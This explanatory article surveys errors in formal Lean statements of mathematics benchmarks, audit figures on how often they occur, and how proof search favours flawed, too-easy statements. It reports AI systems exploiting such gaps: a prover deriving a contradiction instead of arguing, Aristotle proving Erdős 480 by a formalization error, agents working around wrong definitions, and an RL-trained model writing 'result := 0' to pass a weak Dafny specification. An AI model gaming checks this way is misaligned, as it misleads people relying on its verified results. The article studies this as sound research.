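A missing hypothesis usually makes the statement false. In a 1991 olympiad problem, the midpoint of every pair of 997 points in a plane is coloured red, and the task is to prove that there are at least 1991 red points. An early version in CombiBench did not require the points to be distinct, so all 997 could be in the same place, with only one red point. Sometimes the omission is harmless, as in the ProofNet exercise from Axler's textbook that omits "finite-dimensional" and remains true.

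That version had a second error, which made the problem easier. It counted the "midpoint" of each point with itself, so the original points were red too. With 997 equally spaced points on a line, this raises the number of red points from 1991 to 1993. The corrected version fixes both errors; fixing only the first would have left a true theorem slightly weaker than the intended one.

Omitting a condition on the object that a proof must *find* always makes the theorem easier. One textbook exercise asks for a proof that every group with 312 elements has a normal Sylow $p$-subgroup for some prime $p$ dividing 312. (A Sylow $p$-subgroup is a subgroup whose size is the largest power of $p$ that divides the group's size.) The Lean version asks for some $p$ without requiring it to be prime or to divide 312. Ammanamanchi and colleagues point out that $p = 1$ works, because the subgroup is then trivial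 and every trivial subgroup is normal. Requiring $p$ to be prime would not be enough, because the prime 5 does not divide 312 and so its Sylow subgroup is also trivial.

Long texts make omissions more likely. Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science*, used AI agents to formalize a logic textbook. One definition in the book includes the rule that if a claim holds for $y$, it holds for everything. The rule is sound only if $y$ is arbitrary, meaning that no assumption mentions it. Otherwise, someone could assume that $y$ is even and conclude that every number is even. The textbook states this condition at the end of a long definition, and an agent left it out. Lean accepted the result because it allows users to define unsound systems of rules. Agents also missed standing assumptions that the book introduced many pages earlier.

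Hypotheses can also contradict each other. The CombiBench problem on periodic words concerns an infinite word in the letters a and b whose smallest period $N$ is greater than $2^n$. It asks for a proof that at least $n$ finite words are "ubiquitous", meaning that each still occurs in the infinite word after adding either letter at either end. The formal version expressed "smallest period" like this:

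```
(hW' : ∀ N' < N, ¬Function.Periodic W N')
```

This means that no number below $N$ is a period. But 0 is below $N$, and every word has period 0, because shifting it by zero places changes nothing. An AI model derived a contradiction from this in a few lines and so proved the theorem without any argument about ubiquitous words. Considering only $N'$ with $0 < N' < N$ fixes the statement.

### Dropped parts, definitions and answers

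The sixth problem of the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) has two parts. For a triangle with sides $a$, $b$ and $c$, contestants had to prove an inequality that, multiplied out, becomes

$$a^3b + b^3c + c^3a \ \ge\ a^2b^2 + b^2c^2 + c^2a^2$$

and determine when equality occurs. Several versions of the benchmark miniF2F contain only the inequality. A version from the company Harmonic adds the missing part, which is that equality holds exactly when $a = b = c$. In another miniF2F problem, from 1981, the original asks for the value of $f(4, 1981)$. The formal version asks only for the rule that leads from $f(4, y)$ to $f(4, y+1)$, which does not say what any of the values are.

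Omitting a condition from a formal statement can allow several answers to be proved. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which 12 candies are shared among children who get 4 each, so there are 3 children. The formal version omitted the 4 and required only that the answer divide 12, so both 3 and 6 were provable.

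Familiar names from Mathlib also need checking. One algebra problem asks for a proof that every $x$ in a ring satisfies $x^2 = x$, assuming that every non-invertible $x$ does and that the ring is not a division ring, which is a ring where every nonzero element has an inverse. The Lean version assumes instead that the ring is not a field, using Mathlib's `IsField`, which also requires that $xy = yx$. Li and colleagues give a counterexample, the quaternions, which extend the complex numbers. Every nonzero quaternion has an inverse, but the quaternions are not a field because the order of multiplication matters. Their only non-invertible element is 0, which satisfies $x^2 = x$ as the problem assumes, but 2 does not satisfy it. Assuming that the ring has a nonzero element with no inverse fixes the statement.

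A formal statement can also be wrong because it relies on a faulty new definition. *Formal Conjectures* once defined a polynomial with odd coefficients as one where the coefficient of $x^i$ is odd for every $i$. In Mathlib, the coefficients beyond the degree are all 0, which is even, so no polynomial met the definition. Any claim about all such polynomials was therefore trivially true, and any claim that one exists was false. The corrected definition covers only the coefficients up to the degree.

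Problems that ask for an answer have a further weakness. Suppose someone asks for all real numbers with $x^2 = 4$ and leaves a blank in the formal statement:

$$\{x \in \mathbb{R} : x^2 = 4\} = \ \_\_\_$$

Suppose a prover must fill the blank in $\{x : x^2 = 4\} = \_\_$. The expected answer is $\{-2, 2\}$, but Lin and colleagues note that the prover can also repeat $\{x : x^2 = 4\}$. Lean accepts the proof because the two sides are identical. Lin and colleagues' system lets the prover propose new answers only when all existing candidates are whole numbers or decimals, because a number cannot restate the question. Someone has to judge whether other kinds of answer are informative. *Formal Conjectures* puts each answer in a separate definition with a fixed type. Otherwise a prover could change the answer by choosing the type, since $1/2 \cdot 2$ is 0 in the natural numbers and 1 in the rationals.

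### Errors that start in the original

All of these are mistakes in turning a sound question into Lean. *Formal Conjectures* calls this level "translation" and adds two others. At the "underspecified" level, the original is accurate but leaves out details. At the "source" level, the original does not state what its author intended. The paper divides the three levels into six types:

| Level | Type | What goes wrong | Example |
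| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Translation | Syntactic | Lean parses the text in an unexpected way | The misplaced parenthesis in Erdős's limit question |
| Translation | Semantic | The writer overlooks how Lean represents numbers, types or operations | The polynomials with odd coefficients |
| Translation | Misrepresentation | The writer uses a wrong quantifier or connective, or omits a stated hypothesis | Fixing a set of vertices before asking whether any suitable graph exists |
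| Underspecified | Implicit convention | The original omits something that experts assume | A question about all $N$ that concerns only large $N$ |
| Source | Reporting | The statement changes as people repeat it | "At most $\aleph_0$" turns into "$\aleph_0$" |
| Source | Mathematical | The original is itself mistaken | Erdős Problem 728 |

A reviewer who knows Lean can find many translation errors by comparing the formal statement with the original. This comparison doesn't help find errors in the original, since the formal version may match it perfectly. Finding those errors takes someone who knows the mathematics well enough to see that the original is wrong.

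Problem 728 shows how easily a literal reading can miss the point. Given positive numbers $\varepsilon$ and $C$, it asks for whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $n$, with $a$ and $b$ both greater than $\varepsilon n$, such that

$$a!\,b! \ \text{ divides } \ n!\,(a+b-n)! \qquad\text{and}\qquad a + b > n + C\log n.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is below 1, $a = b = n$ works for any large $n$, because both sides of the divisibility condition equal $(n!)^2$ and $2n$ is greater than $n + C \log n$. Erdős presumably meant to ask something harder. The corrected version restricts $\varepsilon$ to small values and adds an upper bound that keeps $a + b$ close to $n$.

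Formalization also exposed gaps in Erdős Problem 978. Let $f$ be a polynomial of degree $k$ with whole-number coefficients that cannot be factored. The original asked whether $f(n)$ is $(k-2)$-power-free for infinitely many $n$, meaning that no prime $p$ has $p^{k-2}$ as a divisor of $f(n)$. After several attempts to write this in Lean, the question acquired three explicit conditions:

- $k$ is greater than 3.
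- $k$ is not a power of two.
- For every prime $p$, there is some $n$ for which $p^{k-2}$ does not divide $f(n)$.

Two short calculations show why such conditions are necessary. If $k = 3$, then $k - 2 = 1$, so $f(n)$ can have no prime divisors at all. It must be 1 or $-1$, which happens for only finitely many $n$. For the last condition, consider

$$f(n) = n(n+1)(n+2)(n+3)(n+4) + 8.$$

This polynomial has degree 5 and cannot be factored. The product of five consecutive whole numbers is a multiple of 120, so $f(n)$ is always a multiple of $2^3 = 8$ and is never 3-power-free. Without the last condition, the answer for this polynomial would be an easy "no".

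Recent papers contain source errors too. Li and colleagues found a theorem stating that a certain kind of hypergraph, a structure whose edges can join more than two points, contains $k$ edges that together cover few points. The hypotheses in both the paper and its Lean version failed to guarantee that the hypergraph had at least $k$ edges. The Fano plane satisfies every hypothesis for $k = 8$ but has only seven points and seven edges.

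### Why easy statements escape notice

Attempts to prove a false statement tend to get stuck, and a counterexample such as the quaternions or the 997 identical points often shows what to fix. People have less reason to look for a mistake when a statement is too easy, because they end up with a valid proof.

Failure to find a proof does not clearly indicate a wrong statement either. The agents in the logic textbook project repeatedly failed to prove a later theorem that used the unsound rule, and could not tell whether the proof was hard or the definition was wrong. A human expert eventually traced the failure to the missing condition. Feng and colleagues also report that agents often worked around a wrong definition instead of correcting it, and built further unfaithful statements on it. For an open conjecture, failure is even weaker evidence of a wrong statement, because nobody expects a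 quick proof.

Small weakenings of provable theorems are the hardest to notice, because an easy proof looks more suspicious when the original problem is hard. A one-line proof of Goldbach's conjecture would alarm any mathematician. But a proof of the 1983 inequality without the equality case would not, because it looks like a correct solution to the first half of the problem. Nor would a proof of the olympiad problem with 1993 red points instead of 1991.

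## How often formal statements are wrong

Published figures for the share of wrong formal statements range from under 1% to about 40%. Much of the spread comes from differences in what each study counted as wrong and who checked the statements.

### miniF2F: easier problems and impossible ones

miniF2F consists of 488 problems from olympiads, other competitions and textbooks, divided equally into a test set and a validation set. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, compared each formal statement with its English version by hand. They found discrepancies in more than half of the problems and errors in about 40% of the formal statements. Some of the discrepancies came from the English side, such as an olympiad question copied without all of its conditions.

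Sixteen problems, 13 of them in the test set, were impossible to prove as written. One asks for a proof that if

$$\sqrt[3]{r} + \frac{1}{\sqrt[3]{r}} = 3, \quad\text{then}\quad r^3 + \frac{1}{r^3} = 5778.$$

In school, students learn that the cube root of $-8$ is $-2$. Mathlib's general power function gives 1 for $(-8)^{1/3}$, because it returns half the cube root of a negative number's absolute value. Some negative values of $r$ therefore satisfy the first equation, and for those values $r^3 + 1/r^3$ is negative.

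Most of the other errors made a problem easier. The review labels 88 statements "simplified" and another 81 "excessively simplified", but a mathematician might call some of these faithful. A problem from a 1990 competition asks for the positive $x$ that solves an equation which, with $u$ written for $x^2 - 10x$, becomes

$$\frac{1}{u-29} + \frac{1}{u-45} = \frac{2}{u-69}.$$

The Lean version also assumed that the three denominators are nonzero. Ospanov and colleagues count this as a simplification, since contestants were not given the assumption and a prover without it must prove three more facts. In ordinary mathematics, though, the equation makes no sense unless the denominators are nonzero. Another "simplified" statement wrote $\log_2 80$ as $\log 80 / \log 2$, which is the same number. Even so, all three AI provers that the review tried failed once the base-2 logarithms were restored.

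The 40% figure is thus based on whether a statement preserves the problem's wording and difficulty, which is a sensible standard for an exam. The share of statements whose *meaning* is wrong must be lower.

### From 97% and 71% to 35%

The review also tested what happens when an AI system starts from the English problem, as a contestant would. A translation model writes the formal statement and a prover tries to prove it. The developers of the translation model Herald had reported 97% accuracy on miniF2F, and those of Kimina Prover had reported proving 70.8% of it. If the two kinds of failure were independent, the combination should solve about

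$$0.97 \times 0.708 \approx 69\%.$$

Ospanov and colleagues measured 34.8%. (Their abstract gives about 36%.)

Part of the loss came from translation errors. Herald's 97% was based on a language model's judgments, but Lean experts accepted only about 66% of its translations. Using 66% in the same calculation gives 47%. Most of the remaining loss came from the benchmark. Kimina Prover scored 70.8% on miniF2F's own formal statements, many of which are simplified, and a faithful translation of the same problem is often harder to prove.

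A verified proof can prove the wrong statement. With Kimina's translation model and a small Kimina prover, Lean accepted proofs for 60.2% of the test problems. Excluding proofs of excessively simplified statements, which would earn little or no credit at an olympiad, lowered the score to 35.2%. So about four in ten of the accepted proofs did not count as solutions to the original problems.

The review produced two corrected versions of miniF2F. The first makes the English and formal statements match and adds the answer to the English where a question asks for one. The second restores the original competition questions, so the system has to find the answer itself. The Kimina pair's stricter score rose from 35.2% to 58.6% on the first version. Some of that gain is probably because a translation that contains the answer no longer counts as a simplification when the English contains it too. But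 the score also rose to 52.0% on the competition version, where the English doesn't give the answer.

Provers that started from the formal statements did worse after the corrections. Here are the test-set results for DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B on the original and the first corrected version:

| Problems | Number | Proved before correction | Proved after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Previously unprovable | 13 | 0 | 5 |
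| Simplified | 40 | 36 | 29 |
| Excessively simplified | 45 | 37 | 27 |
| Whole test set | 244 | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The prover solved five problems that had previously been impossible, but no longer solved seventeen that had been too easy. The overall fall of about five percentage points reflects only the net loss of twelve problems.

The errors also made provers look more alike than they were. Goedel-Prover-SFT proved 33 of the 45 excessively simplified test problems, and its successor, Goedel-V2, proved 42. After the problems were corrected, Goedel-Prover-SFT proved 13 and Goedel-V2 proved 36, so the gap between them grew from nine problems to 23.

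### ProofNet and the five-benchmark audit

ProofNet contains 371 exercises from undergraduate textbooks. Its formal statements were written in Lean 3, and other groups converted them to Lean 4 with few changes. *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024) reports formalization mistakes in 118 entries (31.8%) of the Lean 4 versions and introduces a corrected set, ProofNet#.

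These mistakes can distort scores for translation as well as proof. Some evaluations grade an AI system's translation by testing whether it is logically equivalent to the benchmark's formal statement. If that statement is wrong, a faithful translation fails and one with the same mistake passes.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that provers' pass rates were lower on ProofNet#, a corrected version of ProofNet, than on the original, because errors had weakened some statements and correcting them made them harder to prove. Corrections raised pass rates in another of their tests, which used 20 problems from four datasets. Software had shown all 20 problems to be defective, and the original statements were unprovable, so neither of the two provers tested solved any. After the researchers corrected the statements by hand, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two.

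Their wider audit, published in June 2026, covered miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMATH, CombiBench and ProverBench. Its programs searched Lean statements for common hazards, such as a division with no guarantee that the denominator is nonzero. When a program finds a suspicious pattern, it tries to prove that the pattern is harmless and reports a finding if it cannot. The audit produced 4,833 findings. For 398 of them (399 in one passage), the software also certified an error, for example with a counterexample or a proof that the hypotheses contradict each other.

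The audit's 10,318 entries come from 13 overlapping releases, including seven versions of miniF2F. Two of the seven contain the same statements arranged in different splits, so every finding in one appears again in the other. A single statement can also trigger several warnings, and many warnings are false alarms. For example, the program may not detect that a variable's type guarantees that it is positive. On ProverBench, a language model that reviewed the warnings dismissed 35% of them. The audit therefore does not establish that 47% of the entries are suspect and 4% certainly wrong.

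Half of the 398 certified issues are ProverBench problems written as axioms. This is a serious defect in a benchmark, but the statements themselves may be faithful. The programs also miss most errors of omission because they check only the Lean code. For example, they cannot detect that a formalization left out the second part of an olympiad problem.

The audit certified eight issues, including three counterexamples, in each of the two corrected versions. This is hard to reconcile with the miniF2F review. Ospanov and colleagues say that every corrected statement has a formal proof, and a statement with a valid proof cannot have a counterexample. Either the two teams used different files or one of them made a mistake.

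### Statements that an AI prover refuted

Li and colleagues measured something narrower. Their AI prover, Maestro, can try to prove that a statement is false when it has trouble proving that it is true, and Lean checks the disproof. Across all its benchmarks, Maestro refuted 22 targets:

| Benchmark | Targets | Refuted | Source of the problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PutnamBench | 672 | 2 | Both in the formal version |
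| Lean-IMO-Bench | 60 | 1 | In the formal version |
| arXivLean, June 2026 | 48 | 2 | One in the formal version, one already in the source paper |
| FATE-X | 100 | 6 | Three in the formal versions, three in the original claims |
| NTP4VC | 600 | 11 | Nine in the translation, two in programs that are wrong on purpose |

So only 16 of the 22 are errors of formalization. In FATE-X, a set of advanced algebra problems, one statement about the average number of roots of an irreducible polynomial fails to exclude constants. The constant 2 counts as irreducible among polynomials with whole-number coefficients, but it has no roots.

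NTP4VC consists of claims that must be true for existing programs to be correct. Five of its nine translation errors come from one faulty definition of swapping two array entries, so counting distinct mistakes would give a lower figure than counting affected statements.

PutnamBench does not appear to have had a published human review like those of miniF2F and ProofNet, so Maestro's result is the most informative figure for it. In its best runs, Maestro proved 669 of the 672 statements, refuted two and left one undecided, so at most three are false. Some statements could also be too easy, for example because they omit half of the original problem. Maestro's result puts no limit on how many, because a prover would prove those too.

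### Errors that survived expert review

The miniF2F and ProofNet statements were published before anyone reviewed them this closely. A team at Imperial College London that includes Buzzard took much more care from the start. In *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) wrote formal versions of the main results of 50 papers published since 2020 in the Annals, a leading mathematics journal. They wrote the statements by hand over ten months, and mathematicians with Lean experience then checked each one for missing hypotheses, wrong edge cases and differences from the paper.

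After that review, the team ran three AI audits on every file, two with Claude Fable 5 and one with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. The models could test definitions on special cases and try to prove or disprove simple consequences. People then reviewed their findings. The audits found nothing of mathematical significance in 32 papers, mistakes in the formalization of 11, and assumptions missing from the published versions of the other seven.

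The error rate was 22% even after expert human review. The team corrected all the mistakes before release. By October 2026 it had learned of no others, and outside groups had submitted accepted proofs for 40 of the 50 statements.

The sample probably makes formalization look more reliable than it is in general. The team rated 207 papers by how hard their main theorems would be to state in Lean and began with the easiest. Of the 50 they completed, 36 needed no definitions beyond those in Mathlib. Statements that require long chains of new definitions can go wrong in more places, and the sample includes almost none of them.

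The seven slips in the papers were nearly all trivial. For example, one theorem bounds a probability threshold by an expression with a factor of $\log \ell$, where $\ell$ measures the size of the sets involved. When $\ell = 1$ the logarithm is 0, so the theorem would imply that a positive number is at most 0. Any expert would understand that $\ell$ is at least 2, but the Lean statement must include that condition explicitly.

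### Two counts of fixes in Formal Conjectures

The paper on Google DeepMind's collection, *Formal Conjectures*, counts 291 corrected misformalizations. Browning and colleagues give 511 merged fixes for the same collection as of October 2, 2026. The sources also disagree about its size:

| Source | Fixes | Statements | Fixes per 100 statements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Formal Conjectures*, early version | 291 | 2,615 | 11.1 |
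| *Formal Conjectures*, later version | 291 | 7,559 | 3.8 |
| Browning and colleagues | 511 | 3,604 | 14.2 |

The number of statements nearly tripled between the two versions of the paper, but the number of fixes did not change. Most likely, the 291 fixes were counted on the smaller collection and nobody updated the figure. If so, the rate appears to fall from 11.1 to 3.8 only because the old count was divided by the new total.

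The 7,559 also includes 2,752 tests and supporting lemmas, which the project's website hides by default. Leaving them out gives 4,807, still more than Browning and colleagues' 3,604. Growth after October 2 may explain the difference, or they may have counted differently.

None of the three ratios is an error rate. People can fix one statement several times, and the paper cites four separate changes related to Erdős Problem 128 alone. A high count may also just mean that many people are looking for errors. The 291 do show which errors are common among those found: 140 misrepresented something in the source, 103 came from overlooking how Lean represents numbers or operations, and only nine were slips of syntax such as misplaced parentheses.

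A better estimate comes from an audit of 100 statements drawn at random from those not marked as open problems. The audit combined fixes already made in the collection with checks by people and language models, and found 14 unfaithful statements. Seven differed slightly in meaning from the originals but were at least as hard. Four were unprovable, and three were weaker than intended. These errors therefore had little effect on benchmark scores. No system could score above 96%, and at most two statements could be proved by a trivial shortcut.

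The paper calls 14% a lower bound, since an audit can miss errors. The figure may also understate the rate for research mathematics, because only 50 of the 100 statements were research results. Most of the others were simple tests and supporting lemmas. If all 14 errors were among the research results, the rate there would be 28%.

### Comparing the figures

| Collection | Sample | Who or what judged | What counted | Result |
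| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| miniF2F | All 488 | Human reviewers | Any mismatch, including changes that only reduce difficulty | About 40% of formal statements |
| ProofNet, Lean 4 versions | All 371 | Researchers correcting the set | Formalization mistakes | 31.8% |
| Five benchmarks | 13 overlapping releases | Software | Suspicious patterns; certified defects | 4,833 and 398; no rate |
| PutnamBench | All 672 | AI prover and Lean | False statements only | 2 (0.3%), a minimum |
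| Annals of Mathematics | 50 of the easier papers to state | Human review, then AI audits checked by people | Mistakes left after the human review | 22% |
| Formal Conjectures | 100 at random, excluding open problems | People and language models | Unfaithful statements | At least 14% |

The PutnamBench figure in this table covers only statements that an AI prover could refute, while the ProofNet figure also covers statements that are true but too weak, so the gap between them doesn't show that PutnamBench is a hundred times more reliable. The 22% and 14% figures are more comparable, but with samples of 50 and 100, the difference could easily be due to chance.

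Subject matter also affects the rates. *OEIS Open* (2026), a study of AI proofs of conjectures about integer sequences, describes the risk of misformalization in that field as relatively low because the conjectures mostly involve whole numbers and elementary operations. About 62% of the statements in Formal Conjectures are tagged as number theory, so its rate may not carry over to a field such as symplectic geometry, where Mathlib still lacks many of the basic definitions.

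Comparisons within one collection are safer. Running the same prover on the same problems before and after correction shows how the errors affected its score, provided the Lean version and the number of attempts stay the same. Scores on "miniF2F" can't be compared this way when a paper doesn't name the version of miniF2F it used.

For a reader who has a verified proof, the errors that matter are those that leave a statement provable but weaker than intended. The overall error rate is also the wrong figure for this reader because it includes false statements, which can't be proved. In the Formal Conjectures audit, 3 of the 14 errors were of the weaker, provable kind. In miniF2F, easier statements far outnumbered impossible ones, although some were easier only for a machine.

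## Why strong search finds the gap between statement and intent

If about 3 in 100 formal statements are weaker than intended, as in the audit of Formal Conjectures, far more than 3 in 100 verified results can be wrong, because provers succeed more often on statements that are too easy.

With a weak specification, the checker accepts both intended and unintended solutions. The search normally stops at the first output that passes, which is usually the easiest one to reach. That output is often unintended, because the missing requirement was part of what made the task hard. For example, if a specification for a sorting function requires only that the output be in order, returning the empty list satisfies it and is easier than sorting.

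Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, describe AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes Lean proofs and revises them using the compiler's error messages. In its basic version, many copies work on the same statement independently, and the system stops them all as soon as one has a proof. Suppose a faulty statement has a shortcut that a single copy finds one time in a hundred. A hundred copies then find it with probability

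$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%,$$

and a thousand copies almost certainly do. The system doesn't have to be trying to cheat. A blind search with no idea of the intended meaning would behave the same way, as do the programs that build controllers automatically and sometimes satisfy a specification by breaking its assumptions.

### The chance that a proved statement is wrong

Let $m$ be the share of statements that are misformalized, $w$ the chance that a prover proves a misformalized statement, and $t$ the chance that it proves a faithful one. Out of $N$ statements, the prover proves $mwN$ wrong ones and $(1-m)tN$ right ones, so

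$$P(\text{misformalized} \mid \text{proved}) = \frac{mw}{mw + (1-m)t}.$$

If $m = 5\%$ and $w = 50\%$, then 50 of every 1,000 statements are wrong, and the prover proves 25 of them. The full version of AlphaProof Nexus solved 9 of the 353 open Erdős problems that Formal Conjectures contained in February 2026, which gives a $t$ of about 2.5%. At that rate, the prover proves about 24 of the 950 right statements. About 51% of the proved statements are therefore wrong, although only 5% of all the statements are. If $t$ is 80% instead, the prover proves 760 right statements, and the wrong share is about 3%.

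The values of $m$ and $w$ are guesses, but their product is less arbitrary. It says that 2.5% of all statements are both wrong and proved, which is close to the 3 in 100 that the audit found to be weaker than intended. (The audit left out open problems, so the rate for those may differ.)

Dividing wrong results by right ones isolates the effect of the search:

$$\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{right}} = \frac{m}{1-m} \times \frac{w}{t}$$

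If the prover is as likely to prove a wrong statement as a right one ($w = t$), the proved statements contain the same share of errors as the whole collection. If 5% of the collection is wrong ($m = 5\%$), wrong results outnumber right ones once the prover is more than 19 times as likely to prove a wrong statement as a right one.

Provers usually get good at the easy statements first, so $w$ rises before $t$ does. The table shows the effect on 1,000 statements, 50 of which are wrong. The percentages for $w$ and $t$ are illustrative, except for the 2.5%.

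| Search | $w$ | $t$ | Wrong ones proved | Right ones proved | Wrong share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | 5% | 1% | 2.5 | 9.5 | 21% |
| Finds many shortcuts | 50% | 2.5% | 25 | 24 | 51% |
| Finds nearly all shortcuts | 90% | 10% | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| Also solves most real problems | 90% | 80% | 45 | 760 | 6% |

As provers get stronger, the share of proved statements that are wrong rises and then falls, but the number of wrong statements proved never falls. A reader can be fairly confident in a random result from the strongest prover, but a user who has written a faulty statement is worse off with it than with the weak one, because it will almost certainly return an unintended solution if one exists. The prover may also be able to prove the intended theorem, but that doesn't help if an easier solution passes the checker first.

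$w$ has an upper limit because some wrong statements are false, and no search can prove them. That is why the 3% above is lower than the 5% of statements that are wrong.

Real values of $t$ have risen quickly. AlphaProof Nexus proved 44 of 492 conjectures (9%) from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). In *OEIS Open*, Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 30% of the same conjectures, and Claude Fable 5, with a larger budget, resolved 44% of a random sample of 100. With the same assumed $m$ and $w$, the wrong share would fall from 23% to 8% and then to 6%. But $t$ also depends on the problems, so it will be low again when a company has solved most of one collection and moves on to a harder one.

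### Selection in 700 open problems

One experiment measured the selection effect directly, though with proofs in ordinary language instead of Lean. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran Aletheia, a research agent built on Google's Gemini, on 700 Erdős problems listed as open. Aletheia's own verifier picked out 212 answers as possibly correct. Mathematicians could give a definite verdict on 200 of those:

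- 137 were fundamentally flawed.
- 50 were valid answers to a reading of the problem that Erdős did not intend, often a trivial one.
- 13 were correct answers to the intended problem.

So 50 of the 63 valid answers, or 79%, addressed the wrong question. In the formula, $mw$ was 50/700, or about 7%, and $(1-m)t$ was 13/700, or about 2%, which is close to the success rate of AlphaProof Nexus.

Joseph Myers pointed out in the Zulip Chat Archive that formalization can help separate the 137 flawed answers from the 63 valid ones, but is much less helpful for showing whether an answer proved anything interesting. A Lean checker would have removed the flawed arguments but left the 79% unchanged.

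The experiment probably overstates the problem for Lean in one respect. Feng and colleagues trace most of the misreadings to technical terms with several accepted meanings. The website that lists the problems explains which meaning it uses, but Aletheia didn't have those explanations. A Lean statement fixes one meaning in advance, so the prover can't choose a convenient one. But the person or AI system that writes the statement can still choose wrongly. Other misreadings came from mistakes on the website or in Erdős's own papers, and a faithful translation into Lean would have preserved those mistakes.

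### Training a model on weak specifications

A prover searches for one proof at a time, while training that rewards a model for passing a checker searches for behaviors that pass on many tasks. In the MIT master's thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a small language model to write programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The tasks came from a set of programming problems that already had Dafny specifications. The verifier checked each program the model wrote, and training made rewarded outputs more likely. Programs that compiled but failed verification received a partial reward.

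The average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.022 before training to a peak of 0.581. Tan then looked at what the model was writing. One task, called Cowbell Packing, had a specification whose only requirement on the result was this:

```
ensures result >= 0
```

The model's entire program was `result := 0`, which verifies. The verifier made no mistake, because zero is indeed not negative.

In another task, the program had to compute the remaining usable area of a farm. The specification defined a helper function with the formula $ab - a - b + 1$ and required the result to equal it. The model called the helper. Tan treats both cases as exploitation of the specification, but the cowbell program is wrong, while the farm program returns the right area for every valid input. For someone who wants a working program, the farm case is a failure only as a training exercise, since the model learned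 to copy an answer.

These programs also passed the checks that Tan had added against cheating, such as altering the specification. They had no need to alter it.

Tan inspected only the five held-out prompts whose outputs the training software had logged, so it is unknown how much of the 0.581 came from weak specifications. Two other signs suggest that the problem was common. The logged programs got much shorter early in training and settled into repeated templates. Tan also later had Claude Opus 4.5 rate the tasks for difficulty, faithfulness and leaked answers, and only 196 of the 677 tasks from the original source passed the filter, though some of the rest may have been dropped just for being easy.

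Tan repeated the training on a filtered set drawn from a wider range of sources. The held-out reward peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097. These figures are a poor measure of how much cheating the filter removed, because the new tasks were also harder and required a different output format.

A further run used a larger model, allowed it up to four attempts per task, and showed it the verifier's error messages between attempts. The model solved 31% of the held-out tasks after training, up from 5% before. For this run, Tan removed the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model's behaviour, so only the reward limited how far the model could specialize. A penalty would have discouraged strange outputs, but it might not have prevented `result := 0`, which is ordinary code.

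### Erdős Problem 124

In late November 2025, Boris Alexeev gave Harmonic's AI prover, Aristotle, the Lean statement of Erdős Problem 124 from Formal Conjectures. Aristotle returned a complete proof within hours. The problem had been listed as open for almost thirty years.

The problem starts with different whole numbers $d_1, \dots, d_r$, all at least 3, such that

$$\frac{1}{d_1 - 1} + \dots + \frac{1}{d_r - 1} \ge 1.$$

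The question is whether every large enough whole number is a sum of powers of these numbers, including $d_i^0 = 1$, with each power used at most once. For 3, 4 and 7, the fractions are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, which add up to exactly 1, and the powers are 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27 and so on.

The answer is yes, and the reason is short. List the powers in increasing order and let $x$ be any entry. For each $i$, let $d_i^n$ be the first power of $d_i$ that does not come before $x$, so that $d_i^n \ge x$. The powers of $d_i$ that do come before $x$ add up to

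$$1 + d_i + \dots + d_i^{n-1} = \frac{d_i^n - 1}{d_i - 1} \ge \frac{x-1}{d_i - 1}.$$

Summing this over all $i$ gives at least $x - 1$, so $x$ is at most one more than the sum of everything before it. Brown's criterion then completes the proof. If the earlier entries can make every number up to their sum $s$, and $x \le s + 1$, then including $x$ makes every number up to $s + x$. Repeating this step gives every positive whole number.

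The argument depends on having the 1s. Without them, the list for 3, 4 and 7 starts at 3, so 1 and 2 can't be formed and the criterion fails immediately. Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li had asked a harder question in 1996, in which the small powers are removed first and the $d_i$ have no common factor. In two problem collections from 1997, Erdős allowed the 1s and dropped the condition about common factors, and Aristotle proved this easier version.

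The Lean statement also contained an unintended extra hypothesis. According to *Formal Conjectures*, the proof never used it, so this translation error was harmless. The difference that mattered was between Erdős's own papers.

Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős Problems website, called the AI's proof correct in *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, Buzzard and Xue, 2025), a discussion among Lean users. He said Erdős had asked the problem it solved in at least one source, but that it was the easier of two versions and about as hard as a competition problem. He also doubted that many people had seriously tried to solve it. Alexeev agreed, writing on the problem's forum page that Aristotle had solved "a" version of the problem but not "the" version.

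Whether this counts as an unintended solution depends on what Erdős meant in 1997. Bloom thought Erdős might have miswritten the harder question, but called that pure speculation. Either way, Aristotle settled the version it was given, and nobody seems to have noticed how easy that version was until the proof appeared.

### How many early successes were mistakes

Erdős problem 480 is a clearer case. Harmonic's news page credited Aristotle with solving multiple open Erdős problems. The mathematical physicist John Baez counted three, and noted that Aristotle had found a trivial proof for number 480 by exploiting an error in the formalization.

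There is no good overall count of how often AI provers' results expose misformalized statements. *Formal Conjectures* reports that AI provers regularly try to prove and disprove statements across the collection, and that inspecting their results "primarily reveals misformalizations". That suggests more than half of the inspected results, but the paper gives no figure. It requires someone to inspect every claimed result on an open conjecture.

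Tsoukalas and colleagues had experts check the Lean statement after each of the nine Erdős solutions, so those nine are not an unfiltered sample of what the prover found. For two of them, problems 125 and 741(i), the prover first proved the wrong statement. Both problems concern the "density" of a set of whole numbers, which was formalized in Lean as natural density, the limit of the share of numbers up to $N$ that belong to the set. That limit may not exist. If the share keeps swinging between a quarter and a half, the set has no natural density, so it does not have *positive* natural density either. Its lower density, which is how low the share keeps falling in the long run, is a quarter. In the corrected version of Problem 125, the question is whether the lower density is positive. The system solved that too, by showing that it is zero.

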